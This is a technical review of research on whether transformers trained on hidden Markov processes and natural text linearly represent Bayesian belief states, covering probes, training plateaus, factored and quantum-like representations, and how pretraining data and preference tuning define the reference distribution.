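A flat loss curve does not prove that the two belief states match, even for a network trained on the process itself. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) studied sequences in which each token depends on the previous n − 1. The probabilities differed in every sequence, so the network had to estimate them from the context. On 4-gram data, the test loss paused at the levels that simpler predictors reach using the last two tokens, the last token, or only the overall token frequencies.

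Varre and colleagues base their explanation on the gradient, which is the average product of the error in the predicted probabilities and the sensitivity of the log-probabilities to the network's parameters. If the sensitivity depends only on the last few tokens (and on which process generated the sequence), and the network predicts as well as those tokens allow, the remaining errors average out to zero. The gradient then vanishes, even though a longer memory would lower the loss. They prove that a simplified two-layer transformer approaches this condition as sequence length and parameter size go to infinity. A network can therefore seem to have finished learning while Q is still a simpler process than P. Shai and colleagues could rule this out by calculating the minimum loss and comparing their network's loss with it.

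Low loss is also possible without a long memory. *Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) proves that for an HMM with n hidden states, the best predictor that sees only the last ℓ tokens has an average excess loss of at most (log n)/ℓ, no matter how long the process's dependencies last. When this predictor does badly, the next token is informative about the past, and there are only log n nats of such information to gain. The paper concludes that average error is a poor measure where long dependencies matter. In the 2024 experiment, the target belief and the network's prediction used the same ten tokens at most, so a short memory could not make them differ. With longer contexts, Q could merge histories that P keeps apart with very little increase in loss.

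The bound is also an average over histories drawn from P, so the divergence can still be large after rare histories. An expected divergence of 0.01 nats over ten tokens is compatible with perfect predictions after 99% of histories and a divergence of 1 nat after the other 1%. In Mess3, the string AAAAAAAAAA has a probability of about 2.6%, while ABCABCABCA has a probability of about 1 in 15 million. In 64 million training sequences, the first would appear about 1.7 million times and the second about four times, so the average loss is almost unaffected by whether the network handles the second correctly.

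Unlike the loss, the probe provides evidence about rare strings. The regression, as Shai and colleagues write it, sums the errors over all inputs without weighting them by probability. If they ran it that way, ABCABCABCA counted as much as AAAAAAAAAA, and an error of 0.0004 means the activations also matched b_P on most of the rare strings.

A more basic problem arises when the hidden states barely affect the tokens. Suppose state A emits a 1 with probability 0.51 and state B with probability 0.49, and each state lasts 10,000 tokens on average. An ideal observer can become nearly certain of the state after several thousand tokens. Yet a model that always gives 1 a probability of 0.5 has an excess loss of at most 0.0002 nats per token. This model has a single predictive state, so b_Q never changes, while b_P swings between near-certainty of A and near-certainty of B. Here γ is 0.02, so a difference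 in belief can be fifty times as large as the corresponding difference in prediction.

Even-Dar and colleagues' general bound on the expected KL divergence between the two beliefs is loose even when γ is favourable. With three states, Mess3's γ, perfect emission probabilities and a transition error of 0.001 nats, the bound is about 2.3 nats, more than the 1.1-nat divergence between complete certainty and complete ignorance over three states. The Mess3 calculation above gives a much tighter bound because it uses the measured loss instead of the errors in the matrices.

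A wrong starting distribution does less lasting harm than wrong matrices. In *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) prove that when γ is positive, an observer with the right matrices forgets a wrong starting belief exponentially fast on average. They note that γ can be positive only if there are at least as many possible observations as states, and they leave open how best to extend the condition to several observations at a time. RRXOR has five states and two tokens, so its γ is zero and the next-token distribution alone cannot determine a belief. But the RRXOR matrices imply that any two different beliefs over the five states give different probabilities to some four-token continuation, so if Q matches P closely enough over four tokens, the beliefs must match too.

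### What early checkpoints could show

Early in training Q is still far from P, so the two targets differ and a probe might fit one better than the other. The training curves in the 2024 paper show only the fit to b_P, so they cannot establish which target the network represents. If a network represented b_Q perfectly at every checkpoint, b_Q would move towards b_P as training moved Q towards P, and the error against b_P would fall with the loss. The same curve would appear if the network had instead been building a representation of b_P throughout training and its predictions had improved as a result. Separating these explanations would require a second curve showing the error against beliefs computed from each checkpoint's own Q.

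The stages that Varre and colleagues describe would make such a curve easier to compute. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) tracks the KL divergence between a transformer's predictions and two simple strategies, one that uses overall token frequencies and one that also uses the last token. Around the second sudden drop in the loss, the divergence from the last-token strategy falls and the divergence from the frequency strategy rises. Q is then close to a simple known process whose predictive states a researcher can write down. However, both papers train on processes that change from one sequence to the next, so a transformer trained only on Mess3 may not go through the same stages.

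Suppose it did, and consider a checkpoint where its predictions depend only on the last token. From the first token onwards, Q would have three predictive states. In Mess3's coordinates, these are the beliefs that put 0.85 on the state matching the last letter and 0.075 on each of the others, so the belief geometry of Q would be three points rather than a fractal. The last-token comparison from earlier then helps interpret the probe's error against b_P after three tokens. If that error was close to 0.09, the activations would contain nothing about P, in linear form, beyond what the network's predictions already depend on. If it was far lower, the network would be tracking the true process better than its predictions show.

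Even an untrained network could fit the three points well, because its residual stream starts from the embedding of the last token, which determines which point is the target. A good fit would therefore be very weak evidence by itself, and a researcher would have to compare each checkpoint with the same network before training.

The test is sharper on RRXOR. Any two of its tokens are uncorrelated, so token frequencies and last-token statistics both give a prediction of 1/2 every time. Until the network learns a pattern involving three tokens, Q is a fair coin and b_Q is the same for every history, but b_P already varies with the history. If a probe recovered b_P at that stage better than it could from the untrained network, the result could not be a by-product of the model-relative belief.

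## How small trained models come to hold different belief states

A researcher who wrote the HMM that generated the training data can compute b_P exactly and check where a trained network differs from it. Some differences are in Q, so the network makes different predictions. Others affect only where the network stores the belief state or how it encodes it, and the predictions are still correct. A probe for b_P can perform poorly in either case.

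### Attention can only add

The update rule processes a text one token at a time, and each token's effect depends on the belief before it, whereas attention processes all positions in parallel. In the first layer, the vector that attention carries forward from an earlier position depends only on that position and its token. The later position receives a weighted sum of these vectors.

*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* derives the belief an observer could build under that restriction. Suppose the observer knows only that token z occurred at position s. Starting from the stationary distribution π, the belief just after that token is

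c(z) = πT(z) / (πT(z)**1**).

By position d the process has moved another d − s times, so the belief has become c(z)T^(d−s). Subtracting π leaves the correction that this one token makes to knowing nothing. The constrained belief adds up the corrections from all positions:

r = π + Σₛ [c(zₛ)T^(d−s) − π], for s from 1 to d.

In Mess3, the process moves to each of the other two states with probability x, and a state emits its own letter with probability α. Multiplying a belief by T then shrinks its deviation from π by the factor ζ = 1 − 3x, so the sum becomes

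r = π + Σₛ ζ^(d−s) [c(zₛ) − π].

This has the form of an attention head. The bracket depends only on the token, and the weight in front of it depends only on the distance.

The two rules agree after one token and then separate. With α = 0.6 and x = 0.15, which makes ζ equal to 0.55, they give these beliefs in state A:

| Tokens seen | Full update | Sum of corrections |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.600 |
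| B, A | 0.513 | 0.527 |
| A, A | 0.735 | 0.747 |
| A, A, A | 0.788 | 0.827 |
| a long run of A | 0.818 | 0.926 |

Under the full update, another A adds less when the observer already expects state A. The sum adds the same 0.267 every time, so it overshoots. With the settings of the 2024 experiment (α = 0.85, x = 0.05), two As in a row give 1.29, which is not a valid probability.

To test the prediction, the researchers trained single-layer transformers on Mess3 with many values of α and x. They examined the activations with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance without using a target. For α = 0.6 and x = 0.15, the vectors that attention carried forward formed three clusters at the corners of a triangle, one per letter. The attention weights hardly depended on the letters and fell by a factor of about 0.55 with each step back, as the formula requires.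 Contrary to one prediction, the embeddings at the first two positions pointed the opposite way.

Just after attention, the activations formed a fractal that resembled the geometry of the sums. After the MLP block, they resembled the geometry of b_P. The MLP works on each position separately, so it can only reshape the geometry that attention produced. The match after attention was close for α between 0.2 and 0.6 and got gradually worse outside that range. The paper leaves this decline for future work.

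The comparison of shapes relies mainly on side-by-side plots, which show only part of the variance. At α = 0.6 and x = 0.15, the two plotted components account for 89% of the variance after attention and 77% at the end. A belief over three states has only two dimensions, so the remaining variance reflects something other than a linear copy of the belief.

If the final layer predicts well, Q is close to P, and the sum in the middle of the network matches neither b_P nor b_Q. A probe for b_P at that point could still score well, because the two rules are close on short, mixed histories, as the table shows. Long runs of one letter distinguish the rules better.

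A similar constraint can change Q. If x is above 1/3, ζ is negative, and the corrections must alternate in sign. At x = 0.5, the process always leaves its current state, so an A one step ago is evidence against state A now, while an A two steps ago is evidence for it. Attention weights cannot be negative, so one head cannot produce this alternation. Transformers with a single head learned an incomplete version of the belief geometry and predicted worse. Adding a second head, whose vectors point the opposite way, brought both the geometry and the predictions close to the optimum.

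### Separate beliefs about separate parts

Factoring changes the coordinates of a belief, and sometimes its content. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai and colleagues state when a factored belief is enough. The matrices of the whole process must be products of the matrices of its parts, written

T(x) = T₁(x) ⊗ T₂(x) ⊗ ⋯ ⊗ T_N(x),

where ⊗ multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the next. If the belief starts as a product η₁ ⊗ η₂, the update gives η₁T₁(x) ⊗ η₂T₂(x) before normalisation, which is again a product. Each part can then have its own update rule. The parts may influence one another, provided that the tokens reveal enough to make them independent.

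The main experiment used five parts with three latent dimensions each, so the joint form again needs 242 dimensions and the factored form 10. Each combination of the parts' outputs had its own token, so the transformer's vocabulary had 433 unrelated symbols, including one that marks the start of a sequence. Before training, about 100 directions were needed to cover 95% of the variance in the activations. After training, 11 were enough. Theory predicts 10 for the factored form and 135 for the joint one.

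The residual stream in the main experiment had 120 dimensions, too few to fit the joint form at that threshold. Models with 480 dimensions are stronger evidence, because they had more than enough dimensions for the joint form and still learned a low-dimensional one.

Regressions recovered the belief about each part accurately, but a regression for the joint belief could score much lower. Suppose there are five parts with three states each, the network is always nearly certain of each part's state, and all combinations of states are equally common. The variance of the joint belief is then spread evenly over 242 dimensions, and a linear probe on the factored form can capture only 10 of them. Its best R² is 10/242, or about 0.04, even though the network has lost no information. The score rises when the beliefs are less certain, because products of probabilities that stay close to 1/3 are nearly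 linear in those probabilities.

In all five parts, the belief and the distribution of that part's next output determine each other, as they do in Mess3, so these experiments do not show that the network represents more than it needs to predict the next token.

#### When factoring loses accuracy

Shai and colleagues replaced each token, with probability ε, by a random one. The parts are then no longer independent, because the observer doesn't know which tokens are genuine.

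Suppose, for example, that two parts are each fixed in state 0 or 1 with equal probability. Half of all tokens are random, and the other half are genuine and name both states. When the token "00" arrives, it is equally likely to be genuine or random, so the probability that both parts are in state 0 is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 5/8. The other three combinations have probability 1/8 each. Each part on its own is in state 0 with probability 3/4, and multiplying those probabilities gives 9/16 for the pair. This is too low because learning that one part is in state 0 would make the token more likely to be genuine, and so make the other part more likely to be in state 0.

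Keeping only the two separate beliefs would raise an observer's next-token loss by about 0.009 nats, so training penalizes factoring only weakly in this example.

The transformers in the experiment collapsed to about 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps, whatever the value of ε. They stayed there when ε was small, but when it was large they later spread into more dimensions and recovered accuracy. Shai and colleagues interpret this as a built-in preference for factoring. While such a network ignores the correlations, Q differs from P, and a probe for each part's belief may appear to work while one for the correlations fails. But a dimension count alone can't establish that the correlations are missing, because counting the dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variance leaves out the remaining 5%.

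#### Agents that respond to each other

*Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to agents whose outputs are each other's inputs. It models each agent as a transducer, an HMM whose transitions and outputs also depend on an input. If the observer sees every action and the agents start out independent, the belief about the pair remains a product of two factors, one over the first agent's state and one over the second agent's state together with its pending action. With three states per agent and three possible actions, the joint belief has 3 × 3 × 3 − 1 = 26 dimensions, and the factored belief has 2 + 8 = 10.

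Two agents in feedback can provably generate any joint process over two streams of actions. We therefore learn nothing about a process just from knowing that it can be described this way, and the description saves dimensions only if the agents are small.

In a transformer trained on two interacting agents, linear probes recovered each agent's belief with a held-out R² of at least 0.992. Ehrlich and colleagues then computed the belief about one agent that a different token sequence would produce. They wrote it into the part of the residual stream that tracked this agent and left the other agent's part unchanged. The edit reduced the KL divergence between the model's next-token distribution and the one Bayes' rule gives for the new pair of beliefs by about 98%. Mixing the old and new beliefs gave intermediate predictions.

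This is good evidence that the two beliefs can affect the output separately, at least in that network. But Ehrlich and colleagues found other processes where such edits did not steer the predictions well. The test also measures only the next token, and its target comes from the known agents. In a network that predicts so well, the data-relative and model-relative targets would be almost the same.

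Their last experiment changes P itself. They trained some models on the actions of both agents and others on the actions of only one. Hiding the other agent's actions entangles the two beliefs, and the exact belief grows from 8 dimensions to about 22. Explaining 95% of the variance in the networks also took more dimensions, on average 27 instead of 16, though the number varied widely between runs. A data-relative target must therefore come from the tokens the network receives, so the factored belief of an observer who sees both agents' actions would be the wrong target for a network that sees only one agent's.

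### A smaller state than any hidden Markov model has

In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained ordinary networks on processes of the same type as Singh and colleagues' example, which has three predictive dimensions and no finite HMM.

They use generalised hidden Markov models, which still compute a sequence's probability from a starting vector, a product of matrices and a fixed column vector, but allow entries that are negative or greater than 1. Only the resulting sequence probabilities have to be valid. The state vector updates by the same multiplication and division as before, but it doesn't have to be a probability distribution over hidden states.

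Simplex, the organisation where Riechers and Shai work, explains the difference in terms of certainty. The hidden states of an HMM are mutually exclusive, so certainty about each one is a separate corner of the space of beliefs, and every uncertain belief lies between the corners. Other state spaces don't require states to be mutually exclusive. The state of a qubit, the smallest unit of quantum memory, is a point in a ball, and every point on the surface represents certainty.

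A single qubit can generate the Bloch Walk, a process with four possible tokens, but no finite HMM can. The process's belief states lie in a flat disc through the ball of possible qubit states. The Moon process is called "post-quantum" because it has a three-dimensional generalised model but no finite HMM or finite quantum generator. The network runs on an ordinary computer, and the quantum description is just a compact set of coordinates for predicting ordinary text.

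Riechers and colleagues fitted a linear map from the activations of all layers to the smallest exact state, then compared the angles between pairs of fitted states with those between the true ones. R² was between 0.99 and 1.00 for Mess3, the Bloch Walk and the Moon process. With a classical approximation as the target, it was between 0.42 and 0.56 for the Bloch Walk and 0.36 for the Moon process. The fit to the exact states was also poor for networks with random weights. During training on the Bloch Walk, the error for the quantum state fell by more than 80% in the first 20 to 40 epochs, while the fit to the approximation stayed poor.

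The classical alternative in this comparison is a rather weak one, a Markov model of order 3, in which the next token depends on the last three. After three tokens, an observer of this model is certain of its state, so any two histories give either the same belief or perpendicular ones. A poor fit therefore shows only that the network doesn't linearly represent a separate label for every triple of tokens, and other classical descriptions could still fit. The Markov approximation also did worse than the exact target for Mess3, with an R² between 0.5 and 0.88, even though Mess3 has an exact classical description with three states.

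For any HMM that generates P, the probability of every continuation is a linear function of the belief over the HMM's states. The smallest state is in turn a linear function of a few of those probabilities. It can therefore always be computed linearly from the belief over a larger HMM, but the reverse is not always possible. A successful probe for the smallest state shows that the network holds at least that much information, though it could hold more.

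The reverse failure can occur even in a simple process such as Zero-One-Random. If its state S₀ is split to record the last random bit, a network can discard that bit and still predict perfectly. A probe for the split presentation's beliefs then fails even though Q equals P. With the Bloch Walk, a researcher who insists on a finite HMM has a further problem, because any target beliefs it gives belong to a process other than P.

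### Training that has reached a simpler process

Limited training alters Q, unlike a change of coordinates. The clearest evidence is the loss plateaus that Varre and colleagues observed, which match simpler predictors called k-gram estimators. A k-gram estimator finds where the last k − 1 tokens appeared earlier in the sequence, and predicts each token in proportion to how often it followed them. With k = 1, it uses only each token's overall frequency.

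An intermediate Q of this kind has its own predictive states, which depend on more than the last few tokens because the estimator also uses counts from the whole sequence. For example, the binary texts 01010101 and 00001111 each contain four 0s and four 1s, so at the k = 1 stage they put the model in the same predictive state, where it gives 0 and 1 equal probability as the next token.

Now let P be a process in which each token depends on the one before it, with a uniform prior over the unknown transition probabilities. In the first text, a 0 has followed a 1 three times out of three, so Bayes' rule gives a 0 next with probability (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.8. In the second text, a 1 has followed a 1 three times out of three, so the probability of a 0 is 0.2. The data-relative beliefs therefore differ widely even though the model-relative states are identical.

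If the activations held only what Q needs, no probe could separate these two texts. But the activations may hold more, since an early layer could record which tokens follow which before later layers use that information. Neither Varre and colleagues nor *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* fitted probes for both targets, so the experiments establish the stages in Q but not which belief the activations contain.

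Learning the simpler strategy can delay learning the better one. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, transformers left the plateau sooner and trained much faster on data chosen so that overall token frequencies did not help predict the next token.

Mess3 seems to behave differently. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 transformers with about 142,000 parameters each on the 2024 version of the process, for ten times as many steps as the original experiment. The excess loss and the error of a probe for b_P both fell smoothly, roughly as power laws, and there was no sign that the models stayed at a simpler process for long. Farrugia-Roberts points out that the two errors are correlated, but that it's unclear whether better representations cause the better predictions.

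Farrugia-Roberts then trained one transformer for 100 million steps. Somewhere after 10 million steps, the probe error stopped falling and rose, then later began to level off. The error should have kept falling if the network were steadily approaching b_P. He suggests that the network was approaching something else, since a transformer of finite size cannot express the exact Bayesian belief.

His toy model makes the pattern easy to follow. Let g be the network's current representation, g* the one it is approaching, and g* + δ the exact belief in the same coordinates. The squared error against the exact belief is

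‖g* + δ − g‖² = ‖g − g*‖² − 2(g − g*)·δ + ‖δ‖².

Early in training, the first term is much larger than the others, and the error falls as the network approaches g*. By the end of training, only ‖δ‖² remains. If the exact belief lies near the path to g*, the network passes close to it. For example, suppose one coordinate moves from 0.50 to 0.40 and the exact value is 0.42. Its absolute error falls from 0.08 to zero and then rises to 0.02.

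Farrugia-Roberts devised this explanation after seeing the error rise but before it levelled off, and the model predicted the levelling off. A simple version of the model did not fit the measured curve in detail. The evidence also comes from a single run, and the published curve for that run shows only the probe error.

That leaves open whether Q was moving away from P. The output layer computes logits linearly from the final activations, and logits are the logarithms of the next-token probabilities up to a constant. In Mess3, the belief is linear in the probabilities but not in their logarithms. The final layer could therefore become less linear in b_P while the predictions stayed equally good or improved. Separating the two explanations would require the loss over the same 100 million steps and a probe for b_Q at several checkpoints.

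The table compares the effects of these causes. Where it describes a probe that nobody has run, it gives what the theory implies.

| Cause | Effect on Q | Effect on a probe for the data-relative belief |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer attention can only sum contributions | None, if later computation corrects the sum | Inexact in the middle of the network; accurate near the output |
| One attention head on a process with alternating corrections | Q differs from P | Recovers only part of the geometry |
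| Separate beliefs about independent parts | None | Accurate for each part; can score very low for the joint belief |
| Separate beliefs about dependent parts | Q misses correlations until the network learns them | Can be accurate for each part; misses the correlations |
| A smaller presentation of the same process | None | Accurate for the smallest state; can fail for a larger HMM's belief |
| Training paused at a k-gram stage | Q is a simpler process | Fails wherever Q merges histories, unless the activations hold more than Q uses |
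| Very long training of a small network | Q cannot match P exactly; no measurement shows whether it moved away | In one run, the error fell, rose and began to level off |

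## What the true process could be for natural text

In the experiments on small models, researchers knew P because they had written it. Nobody has written down the process behind natural text, and "the process that generated the text" could mean at least four things:

- the writers, together with the circumstances that influenced what they wrote
- the distribution over text alone that remains after averaging over those circumstances
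- the finite corpus that a model trained on
- the mixture of sources that the corpus came from

These candidates can give different data-relative belief states for the same text.

### Writers and their circumstances

Corielli (2026), in *The Need for an External Observer Formalizing the Sufficiency Gap*, uses a distinction from his earlier work between three distributions. The full conditional process gives the probability of the next token given both the preceding text and the circumstances Z, which include facts about the world and the writer's beliefs and goals. The marginal text-only law averages over Z, weighting each possibility by its probability given the text:

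p_marg(next | text) = Σ_z p_full(next | text, z) p(z | text)

The model-induced distribution is the one a trained model outputs. It is Q in this report's notation, and the other two distributions are candidates for P.

The target of next-token training is the text-only law, because the model never receives Z. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, describe the same averaging over writers. In their example, a legendary Viking is more likely to produce the text "We swung our swords. That was ever so long ago." than a Reddit user reviewing a coffee maker, and the text's overall probability is a weighted sum over all such writers. They use "belief state" for the facts a writer takes to be true, which in this report's terms is a hidden state of the process.

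Averaging over writers preserves some information about their beliefs. Suppose half of all writers believe that John has one cat and half believe that he has two. Each writes two sentences, each time choosing at random from those they believe among "John has at least one cat" and "John has at least two cats". The texts "two, one" and "two, two" then each have probability 1/8, while "one, two" has probability 1/8 and "one, one" has 5/8. Merrill and colleagues prove that, for writers like these, one sentence entails another exactly when the first is as likely to be followed by the second as by itself. They prove a similar result for writers who balance informativeness against brevity. We can therefore use the text-only law to determine whether one sentence entails another, but only with an assumption about how writers choose their sentences.

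### A perfect predictor in the wrong regime

Corielli uses a process with two regimes to show what the averaging loses. In the alternating regime, each token is the opposite of the one before. In the random regime, each token is a fair coin flip. At each step, the process stays in its current regime with a fixed probability, and an observer sees only the tokens.

For a numerical example, let that probability be 0.9, let both regimes be equally likely at the start, and let the first token be random in either case. If π is the belief that the alternating regime will produce the next token, the next token differs from the last with probability (1 + π)/2. Applying Bayes' rule gives:

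| Tokens seen | Belief in the alternating regime, π | Chance that the next token differs from the last | Entropy of the prediction, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.811 |
| 0, 1 | 0.633 | 0.817 | 0.687 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.809 | 0.905 | 0.454 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.100 | 0.550 | 0.993 |

Suppose the text is 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and the random regime is about to produce the next token. The true entropy is 1 bit, but the ideal text-only predictor has an entropy of 0.454 bits. Corielli calls the difference of 0.546 bits a sufficiency gap, because the text is not sufficient to identify the regime. More data or a larger network would not remove the gap, since this predictor already matches the text-only law. Its expected log-loss here is 1.77 bits, against 1 bit for an observer who knows the regime.

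The predictor is overconfident only when the random regime happens to look orderly. Among all texts that begin this way, the alternating regime produces the next token 81% of the time, so the predictor is calibrated. When the regime is alternating, the predictor is less confident than an observer who knows the regime and has an entropy of zero. Averaged over both regimes, the informed observer's entropy is 0.19 bits, below the predictor's 0.454.

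Both observers have a data-relative belief. The informed observer's belief in the alternating regime is 0 or 1, and the text-only observer's is 0.809. A network that receives only text can at best represent the text-only observer's belief.

This affects probes trained on labels for the true regime. The best prediction of a 0-or-1 label from text is the text-only belief. Over all six-token texts in this example, the belief has a variance of 0.091 and the label has a variance of 0.25. A probe on a network that represented the belief perfectly could therefore reach an R² of only about 0.37 against the labels, though it would reach 1 against the belief itself. The low score would be due to information missing from the text rather than a fault in the network.

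Extra evidence can narrow the gap. Corielli adds a signal that represents a retrieved document, a tool's output or a human check, and that identifies the regime correctly with probability γ. If the signal indicates the random regime, the belief of 0.809 drops below one half only if γ is above 0.809. With γ = 0.9 the belief falls to 0.320, and with γ = 0.7 it falls to 0.645. The calculation assumes that the model has learned how such signals relate to the regimes. If it has not, adding the signal to the prompt changes the data-relative belief but may not change the model-relative one.

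As Corielli points out, the model cannot calculate the gap from its own text-only predictions, because that requires the probabilities given Z. Neither the text-only law nor Q specifies those probabilities.

### The corpus and the population behind it

One could avoid hidden circumstances by taking P to be the training corpus itself, which is at least a definite object. Its hidden states could be the positions in its documents, and the belief state would be a distribution over the positions that fit the text so far. Once a passage matches only one document, the belief state is certain, and so is every later token up to the document's end, so an optimal predictor for this P must recite the corpus. The belief state is undefined for a passage that matches no document.

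Researchers usually want the larger distribution of which the corpus is a sample. Word counts can't recover that distribution for long texts. Merrill and colleagues estimate that applying their entailment test with sentence counts would take about 10¹⁰ sentences for four-word sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, and about 10¹⁷ for ten-word sentences. These figures apply only to that test, but any particular context of thousands of tokens is far rarer than a ten-word sentence. After most long contexts, a corpus contains at most one continuation, which is very little evidence about the probabilities of the others.

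A language model still assigns those probabilities by generalising from other texts. Its architecture and training therefore help determine Q where the corpus provides almost no check on it. A second model trained on the same corpus could generalise differently, and counting could not show which of the two was closer to P.

There is probably also no single larger distribution to approach. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, assume a persistent distribution behind the training text but acknowledge that this is probably an oversimplification, since language changes. For example, the probability of a particular surname after "the president" depends on the year the text was written. To get a definite P, a researcher has to choose which years to include and how much weight to give each.

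### Mixtures of sources

Developers assemble a corpus from many places, and Simplex gives Reddit, Wikipedia and Python code as examples. One can model this as a two-step process that first picks a source and then lets it generate a whole document. If source c has weight w_c and gives a text the probability P_c(text), Bayes' rule gives the belief about which source is active:

P(c | text) = w_c P_c(text) / Σ_k w_k P_k(text)

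Each source can have its own hidden states, so the full belief state covers both the source and its state. The probability that source c is active and in state i is P(c | text) times the probability of state i computed from the text with source c's own matrices.

Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, use such mixtures to explain why language models predict better as they see more of a document. In one of their toy datasets, half of the sequences mention Mr. Dursley and the other half Mr. Wonka, among filler words. The first of these names to appear identifies the source, and a trained transformer predicted later names with high confidence. When sources instead differ only in how often they use the same tokens, an observer has to collect evidence gradually.

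Their coin experiment is an example of the gradual kind. Each training sequence records the flips of one coin, drawn from a bag of N coins whose chances of heads are evenly spaced between 0 and 1. With N = 3, the chances are 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. The researchers calculated how well an ideal observer would predict a fair coin from the bag, and compared this with how well transformers trained on sequences of about 100 flips predicted it.

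The calculated loss rises at first. Before any flips, the observer gives heads a probability of 0.5, which is right for the fair coin. A first flip of heads shifts the observer's belief towards the heads-biased coins. With 3 coins in the bag, the predicted probability of heads becomes 0.583 and the expected loss on the next flip is 1.02 bits, compared with 1 bit for someone who knows the coin is fair. With 29 coins, the probability becomes 0.656 and the loss is 1.07 bits. As flips accumulate, the observer recognises that the coin is roughly fair and the loss falls back towards 1 bit, more slowly when there are more coins.

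The transformers' losses followed these curves closely, but only when each sequence began with a special token. Without it, the networks did not fit the first few positions even approximately. Averaged over all the coins in a very large bag, the excess loss after ℓ flips is about 1/(2ℓ) nats. The close match in predictions is good evidence that Q had come close to the mixture, but the experiment did not test how the networks represented the belief about the coin.

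It also shows that the process behind a particular text can be the wrong reference. A fair coin produced the test sequences, and a belief computed from that coin alone never changes, because there is nothing to infer. A network trained on the whole bag should start by giving heads a probability of 0.5 and raise it to 0.656 after one head. Bayes' rule requires this change for the distribution the network trained on, even though it looks like an error when judged against the fair coin. Riechers and colleagues stress that a network's performance on one task depends on all the others in its training data.

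Whether a source is "really" there is a further question. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) discusses a story in which the word "bar" affects the probabilities of words much later in the story. A statistician can model this as a long-range dependence between words or as a hidden context for the whole document.

With coins, the two descriptions can be exactly equivalent. If the coin comes from a very large bag, an observer who has seen k heads in ℓ flips gives heads a probability of (k + 1)/(ℓ + 2). Another process uses an urn that starts with one ball marked "heads" and one marked "tails". At each step someone draws a ball, reads it out, and puts it back with another of the same kind. After k heads in ℓ draws, the probability of heads is again (k + 1)/(ℓ + 2), so the two processes generate the same distribution over text.

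An observer of the bag has a belief about the coin's bias that is spread out at first and narrows over time, while an observer of the urn always knows its contents, since they follow from k and ℓ. The predictive states are the same in both descriptions. Records of where documents came from can justify a variable such as "Wikipedia", but the distribution over text alone does not require it. Riechers and colleagues also mention language, genre, author and attitude, any of which could define the sources in a mixture.

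### Three readings of a model's probabilities

Even with P fixed, people disagree about what a model's output should match. Wagner and Abend distinguish three distributions that researchers often confuse. For example, a coin might land heads 60% of the time, while 70% of the texts that mention a result say "heads".

| Distribution | What it describes | Probability of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | How often writers continue the text this way | 0.7 |
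| Event | How often the event happens | 0.6 |
| Response | Which answer to give if the aim is to be right most often | 1 |

The completion distribution is the text-only law, while the event distribution is about Z. The two agree only if writers report events faithfully and without selecting which ones to mention. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models overestimate how often bananas are green, presumably because writers rarely mention that a banana is yellow.

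The response distribution puts all its probability on the most likely answer, because always guessing heads is right 60% of the time, compared with 52% for guessing heads 60% of the time. This distribution can arise without special training. If the text describes someone who has not seen the coin and must predict it, a rational writer would always have them answer "heads". A model that matches P would then give "heads" a probability near 1, although, as Wagner and Abend note, real people add some randomness to their guesses.

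The form of the prompt can therefore change which distribution is appropriate. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should give "are" about the probability that the word has there in ordinary text. If the prompt instead asks which word is most likely to come next, and "are" is the most frequent continuation, its probability should be close to 1. Wagner and Abend argue that earlier researchers were wrong to treat the difference between such results as a defect. A researcher who computes a data-relative target for the question should likewise use P after the question, not after the sentence fragment alone.

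A model can also give a confident answer while holding a less confident belief. Whether a coin has a 60% or 90% chance of heads, the response distribution gives the answer "heads" a probability of 1, so the immediate answer does not distinguish the two cases. But if the user might next ask how likely heads was, and the model would correctly report 60% or 90%, then the two histories have different continuations under Q and are different predictive states. Wagner and Abend consider asking for the probability in words to be the only common method whose aims suit obtaining event probabilities, though models can be unreliable at it.

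### What post-training does to the reference

Developers rarely deploy a model straight after pretraining, when it learns to predict a large corpus. Many first fine-tune it on example responses. These examples are also a corpus, and the model still learns to predict its tokens. A data-relative belief can then refer to the process that produced the examples instead of the one that produced the pretraining corpus.

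In preference tuning and other forms of reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. This training does not aim to match the distribution of any corpus. If reward is the only goal, the best policy puts all probability on the highest-scoring response. Developers usually also penalise the model for moving away from its pretrained distribution, as Wagner and Abend describe.

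If the penalty is β times the KL divergence of the tuned distribution q from the pretrained distribution p₀, written KL(q ‖ p₀), the optimum has a simple form:

q*(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / C,

where y is a response, r(y) is its reward and C makes the probabilities sum to 1. The objective for any q equals a constant minus β KL(q ‖ q*), so it is highest when q is q*. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) likewise analyses alignment through a reward for whole sequences and the distribution that maximises it.

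Suppose the pretrained model gives heads a probability of 0.6 for the coin above, and a correct guess earns a reward of 1. The expected reward is 0.6 for "heads" and 0.4 for "tails". With β = 0.1, the tuned probability of heads is 0.917. This number depends on β and would be closer to 1 with a weaker penalty. It is neither the coin's bias nor the frequency of "heads" in any corpus.

One could reply that the pretraining corpus still serves as the reference. The penalty keeps the tuned model near the pretrained one, and b_P remains defined for any text that P can produce. In some cases it even contains everything needed to compute the tuned belief. Suppose the reward still to come depends only on the tokens still to come. The belief under q* is then b_P with each state's probability multiplied by the average of exp(r/β) over the continuations from that state, and rescaled to sum to 1. (This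 assumes that p₀ matches P.)

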